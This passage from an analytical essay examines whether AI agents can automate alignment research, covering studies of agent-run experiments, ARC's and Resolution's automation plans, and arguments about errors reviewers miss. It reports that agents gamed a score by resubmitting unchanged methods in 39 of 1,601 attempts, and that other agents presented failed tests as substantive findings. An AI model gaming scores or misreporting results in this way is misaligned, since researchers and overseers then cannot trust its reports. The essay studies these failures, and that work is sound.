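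Many of OpenAI's manuscripts also have no Lean version yet, and the company admits that some of these could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The independent mathematicians who advised OpenAI said people would need time to understand the work and connect it to what they already know. Alignment theory doesn't have a large profession to do that reading, as mathematics does.

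### When the task comes with a score

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested AI agents on experimental alignment work. The study is good evidence of what agents can do once people have decided what counts as success, but it is not direct evidence about theory.

The three researchers chose ten failures that public tests measure, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For each failure, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, trained it for about half an hour, received a score and tried again. The best methods significantly reduced all ten failures. The improvement held on a test the agents had never seen and in models up to 4.7 times as large.

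For comparison, 28 researchers who had each published a paper on at least one of the failures had up to eight hours each to propose a method. Their ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents found a better method for all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150, so five agents beat the best human idea for about $130 per failure, not counting the computing used for training.

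The comparison favors the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing a score, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Another result is harder to dismiss. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others, and the two sets did about equally well.

The agents' results still depended on experienced researchers, who had contributed the tests. When the agents worked towards a single test for a failure, their methods did not generalise, so people had to choose several good measures of the same thing. The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, such as eliciting latent knowledge, the subject of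 ARC's prize.

A program can score some of ARC's work by comparing ARC's estimation methods with random sampling. AI agents could try thousands of candidate methods on small networks, but a method that scores well there may still be useless on a large trained network.

### When it doesn't

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on a task much closer to ordinary research in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They took the central questions of two unpublished machine learning papers and gave each to an agent with six days, $3,000 for its running costs, and additional computing for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

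The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the authors had taken. Both papers were still clear rejections, scoring 2 and 1 out of 6 overall. The agents tested their hypotheses on small or artificial datasets, then presented the failures as substantive findings. Both agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

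The agents also had plenty of criticism. They sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which raised many of the objections that the authors later made. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and carrying on. The obstacle was evidently that they did not change course when they needed to, which is the part of research that students ordinarily learn from a supervisor.

Two papers are a small sample, and the authors knew they were grading an AI system's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all of the same problems, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both released stronger models since. Neither research question was theoretical. A theorist could at least use proofs to learn that an approach had failed, but she would have no dataset from which to learn that the question was a bad one.

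### What ARC and Resolution plan to do

Christiano writes in *Returning to ARC* that language models can increasingly automate technical work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC). For now, this means that ARC's researchers use AI heavily. He wants to hire someone to lead this effort, build better tools, and secure access to models and computing. ARC's jobs page invites expressions of interest from automation engineers but gives no date for hiring them. These would be new posts to fill, though MIRI found in 2017 that engineers were much easier to recruit than theorists.

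Resolution is betting far more on automation. Its founders expect most of their impact to come from succeeding at it, "which means lots of tokens", the units of text by which AI companies charge. They planned to raise $100–150 million at first, and to prepare to raise at least ten times as much if they could show that many lines of research were progressing in parallel. In 2016 Soares thought MIRI could use at most $3–4 million a year. Salaries alone could not explain the difference, since even 80 people at $1 million each would cost $80 million a year.

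The founders argue that theory suits automation because a proof helps screen out bad ideas before anyone spends money on experiments. Irving, one of the founders, made a similar case in an interview with 80,000 Hours. According to a summary by the host, Tom Reed, models can propose conjectures, look for counterexamples, run numerical experiments and verify proofs.

Resolution expects to start with something like AI-assisted programming, in which people and models take turns building up a large piece of work. Its founders think that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that current models lack the best researchers' judgment about what to prove. They hope to record how experienced researchers make these choices so that models can learn from them. This plan increases the need for good theorists, at least at first.

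Money also can't buy access to every model. OpenAI has given no date for releasing the one that wrote the 722 manuscripts. Resolution expects that some of the strongest models will stay restricted for long periods, and that companies may refuse to share them with outside groups that haven't invested heavily in security. That investment would be much harder for a five-person group to afford than for a group with $160 million.

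Neither Christiano's post nor Resolution's announcement cites an alignment theorem that an AI system mainly proved, and one is hard to find elsewhere. Resolution's example of what AI can do in mathematics is the unit distance problem. One likely reason for the lack of alignment examples is that the field has some precise open questions, but nothing like the hundreds in Bloom's catalogue. Resolution's founders mention that work on ARC's approach has been producing conjectures in complexity theory that specialists elsewhere might be able to settle.

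A funder could learn a lot by paying theorists to write down 68 such questions and then trying a strong model on each. At Epoch AI's limit of $300 per attempt, the computing would cost at most $20,400. Most of the expense would be the theorists' time, and they might not be able to think of 68 questions.

### Errors that reviewers miss

The most serious objection to automated alignment research concerns questions whose answers nobody can check. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) presents this objection in detail and argues against relying on automation. Irving, a co-founder of Resolution, is one of its four authors.

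They distinguish crisp tasks, where experts reliably agree on the right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Proving a theorem is crisp. Deciding what an experiment on a weak model implies about a much stronger one is fuzzy, and people may misjudge it in systematic ways. In most sciences, researchers discover this kind of mistake when a later experiment fails. With a very capable AI system, developers might discover it only after they have deployed the system and lost control of it.

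Human researchers make such mistakes too, but Bowkis and colleagues expect AI systems' mistakes to be harder to spot. Developers train models partly on human approval, which discourages the errors that reviewers notice but not the ones they miss. A model's mistakes may also be unlike those reviewers usually look for. Thousands of copies of one model share the same training, so they may all make the same mistake.

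That last point can badly distort judgments about safety. Suppose ten studies each conclude that a system is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on an assumption that has a 5% chance of being false, and would all be wrong without it, the chance is at least 5%. A reader who treated the studies as independent would then be far too confident, even if each study was careful.

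How much of this applies to theory depends on the part of the work. Lean, a proof checker, will reject a model's fake proof of a false conjecture. But Resolution's founders accept that their theorems will rest on assumptions that real neural networks don't strictly satisfy. Somebody has to judge how much the difference matters, because a proof checker can't. Resolution also plans to test its theories with experiments, so an error would have to go undetected by both methods. Its founders still say they are not confident that automation will work in time.

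### Does the shortage ease or move?

Suppose a theorist's typical project takes 100 hours, of which 60 are spent on proving and checking and 40 on choosing the question, finding definitions and interpreting the result. If AI systems take over the 60 hours, she can finish 2.5 times as many projects. If she needs 15 hours per project to read and understand what they produce, she can finish about 1.8 times as many.

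| Hours AI takes over, out of 100 | Hours spent reading its work | Projects finished, compared with before |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0 | 2.5 times |
| 60 | 15 | 1.8 times |
| 60 | 60 | No change |
| 90 | 15 | 4 times |

If AI made ARC's five researchers 1.8 times as productive, they would do the work of about nine. Hiring four more at $400,000 each would cost $1.6 million a year, so the group could sensibly spend up to that much on computing instead. That spending would produce more theoretical work without more theorists, and faster than any training programme could.

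But $1.6 million would pay for more than 5,000 attempts at $300 each, or over 1,000 a year for each researcher. If every proof came with a Lean check, and models succeeded as rarely as Astra did on Bloom's problems, the researchers would need to read only about 160 proofs. Without Lean, they would have to read thousands of plausible failures. In either case, the five researchers would first need to think of 5,000 problems worth solving, and they would run out of problems long before they spent the money.

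Experimental researchers describe the opposite shortage. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that they have far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. Automation would help theorists a great deal if they were in the same position. Some seem to be, since Winer wants to hand ARC's search for estimation methods to academics. But the question of what a model should be aligned to is much harder to hand over.

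Christiano expects judgment to remain scarce. He warns in *Returning to ARC* that AI systems' conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance, which would put more pressure on the few people able to judge it. Even if AI systems produce good solutions, people might not be able to understand and trust them in the months available.

Both readings can be right. In the example, computing time becomes a good use of money, but a new theorist also produces 1.8 times as much as before, so a group has more reason to hire one. The kind of theorist worth hiring does change, though. AI systems can now do much of what ARC's three-hour puzzle test measures, and someone who is slow at proofs but reliably notices when a definition is wrong might fail that test.
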